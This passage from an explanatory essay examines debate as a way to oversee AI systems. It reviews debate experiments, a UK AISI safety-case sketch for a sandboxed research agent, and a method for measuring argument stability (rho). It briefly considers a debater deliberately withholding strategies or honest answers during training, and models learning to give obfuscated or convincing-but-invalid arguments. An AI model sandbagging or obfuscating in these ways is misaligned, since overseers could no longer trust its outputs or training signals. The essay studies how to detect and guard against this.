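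A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative about honest debaters. Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob with the true answers. Bob learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too stubborn or its verdicts too noisy, so Bob's trouble convincing it may be due to a poor judge rather than to knowledge he couldn't put into words.

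Proof-writing systems may already use a form of debate. Li and colleagues describe how Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models in mathematics, with one model criticizing a proof and another criticizing the criticism. If a proof is short enough for the critics to read in full, a competent critic can check every step, so debate can work even though one wrong step would ruin the proof. Success with such proofs therefore wouldn't show that debate works on arguments too long to write out.

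### A test of prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou's experiment, in which the debaters failed to learn their roles, is the only one discussed here where a model split claims repeatedly, as the theorems require. The task was to answer questions about long passages, and larger commercial models judged the final claims by majority vote. In one example from the paper, the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, although it could read the passage.

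Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their claim that the failure is structural and not a result of their models' small size. They list the small models among their limitations, and they trained the 8-billion-parameter model for only 120 rounds, over four days. They also trained the estimator to match the judges' verdicts directly, instead of through the payments that the theorem analyzes. An estimator that can't judge simple claims doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so its failure is weak evidence of how a capable one would do.

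They didn't measure stability either. Their table of assumptions lists stable decompositions, but they only checked whether the parts were relevant to the original claim. A decomposition can be relevant but unstable, as in a correct proof where every step matters. None of the 2026 experiments estimates ρ, and there seems to be no published estimate for arguments that language models write.

### What a safety case would need

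A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. In the 2025 sketch by UK AISI, written by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, the system is an AI agent that does research for its developer in a data center with no outside connection. It works for about 12 hours on a task that would take people one to two weeks, and sends back a report. The developer then resets the data center. The case rests on four claims:

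1. Training has taught the debaters to play close to their best.
2. When they do, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. This fraction doesn't grow while people use the agent, because training continues.
4. So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The second claim depends on stability. UK AISI explicitly assumes that the computation behind an answer isn't sensitive to small changes in the probabilities that go into it. The sketch relied on the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate, but the July 2026 correction made the stability condition stricter, so a developer would now have to show more.

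Solvability matters for the sketch's first claim, which requires a mathematical proof that some pair of efficient models could play close to their best. But the theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumes that Alice can answer the parts of her argument, so a developer who used it would still need evidence that a real model can do this on nearly all questions. UK AISI raises the related concern that models may struggle to turn knowledge they acquired as heuristics into deductive arguments.

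In the sketch, the evidence that training has settled is diminishing returns and outputs that look reasonable. Kenton and colleagues found evidence of this kind by having each debater play slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Bob seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training, and Alice at about 40%. However, a model could also stop improving because it avoids trying certain strategies, so that training never rewards them. For example, Alice might avoid a particular honest answer to keep people from learning it.

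The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the debaters play well. UK AISI asks for a guarantee against it and says that nobody knows how to provide one. One of its ideas is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. The sketch also assumes that human judgments reliably reward correct answers, just as the theorists assume that the box answers correctly. UK AISI doesn't think a strong case of this kind is possible yet.

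### How to measure ρ

Researchers could test both conditions with current models. They would need questions whose answers they know but the judges don't, such as whether a change to a program contains a bug that somebody found later. One copy of a model would argue for the right answer and another for a wrong one. If each argument splits into five parts, each of those into five more, and each of those into five again, it has 155 parts, 125 of which are not split further.

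To calculate ρ, the researchers need the aggregator, but people seldom state one in ordinary arguments. The researchers could find it by asking people whether they would still accept the conclusion under each of the 32 combinations of true and false for the five parts. The linear program then gives ρ for that split. The table shows ρ for some possible results when Alice says that all five parts are true, and the product if every split is like this.

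| When people accept the conclusion | ρ | Product over three levels |
|---|---|---|
| At least three parts are true | 1.67 | 4.6 |
| At least three are true, including the first | 2.33 | 12.7 |
| All five are true | 5 | 125 |

The first two rows differ by only a few of people's answers, so a careless answer could noticeably change the estimate. Several people should judge each combination, and the researchers should report how much ρ varies between them. Judging all 31 splits in an argument would take 992 judgments. Following one random path through the tree takes only 96 per argument, or about 38,000 for 400 arguments, but it could miss a fragile split elsewhere.

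Solvability needs a separate check. The researchers would ask fresh copies of Alice about every part, without telling them the conclusion, and compare their answers with experts' answers. High accuracy on single parts isn't enough. If Alice has a 98% chance of getting each part right and her errors are independent, she gets all 155 right only 4% of the time. The equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate holds only if she fails on at most a tiny share of questions.

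The researchers could then check whether the false arguments that Bob can't refute tend to have a high ρ. They would ask him which part is wrong, and treat an argument as obfuscated if he knows the conclusion is false but his doubts are spread evenly across the parts, as in the debate about the ball. The theory predicts that such arguments will have a high ρ. If the product is 5 and the conclusion is false, a random check finds a false final part at least 20% of the time. So if a hundred random checks found no false part, either people accepted a split that wasn't valid or they judged some of the final parts wrongly. Both would matter, since models in training may learn to propose splits that sound convincing.

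The arguments for true answers matter more, because the theory doesn't determine their ρ. If most have a product below 20, a limit on ρ would reject obfuscated arguments and accept most true answers. If the products often reach the hundreds, the limit would also reject many true answers. The honest physics arguments from 2020 suggest that this could happen. The researchers could estimate the share of true answers that passes to within about 7 percentage points by testing 200 of them.

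Training has so far given models little incentive to write stable arguments, and an honest Alice needs only one stable argument per question. The researchers should therefore ask for several arguments per question and record the one with the lowest ρ among those whose parts Alice can answer. The share of true answers that pass would still be a lower bound on what models could achieve. Repeating the measurement after rewarding models for low ρ would show how much of the fragility comes from the questions rather than from the way models now argue.
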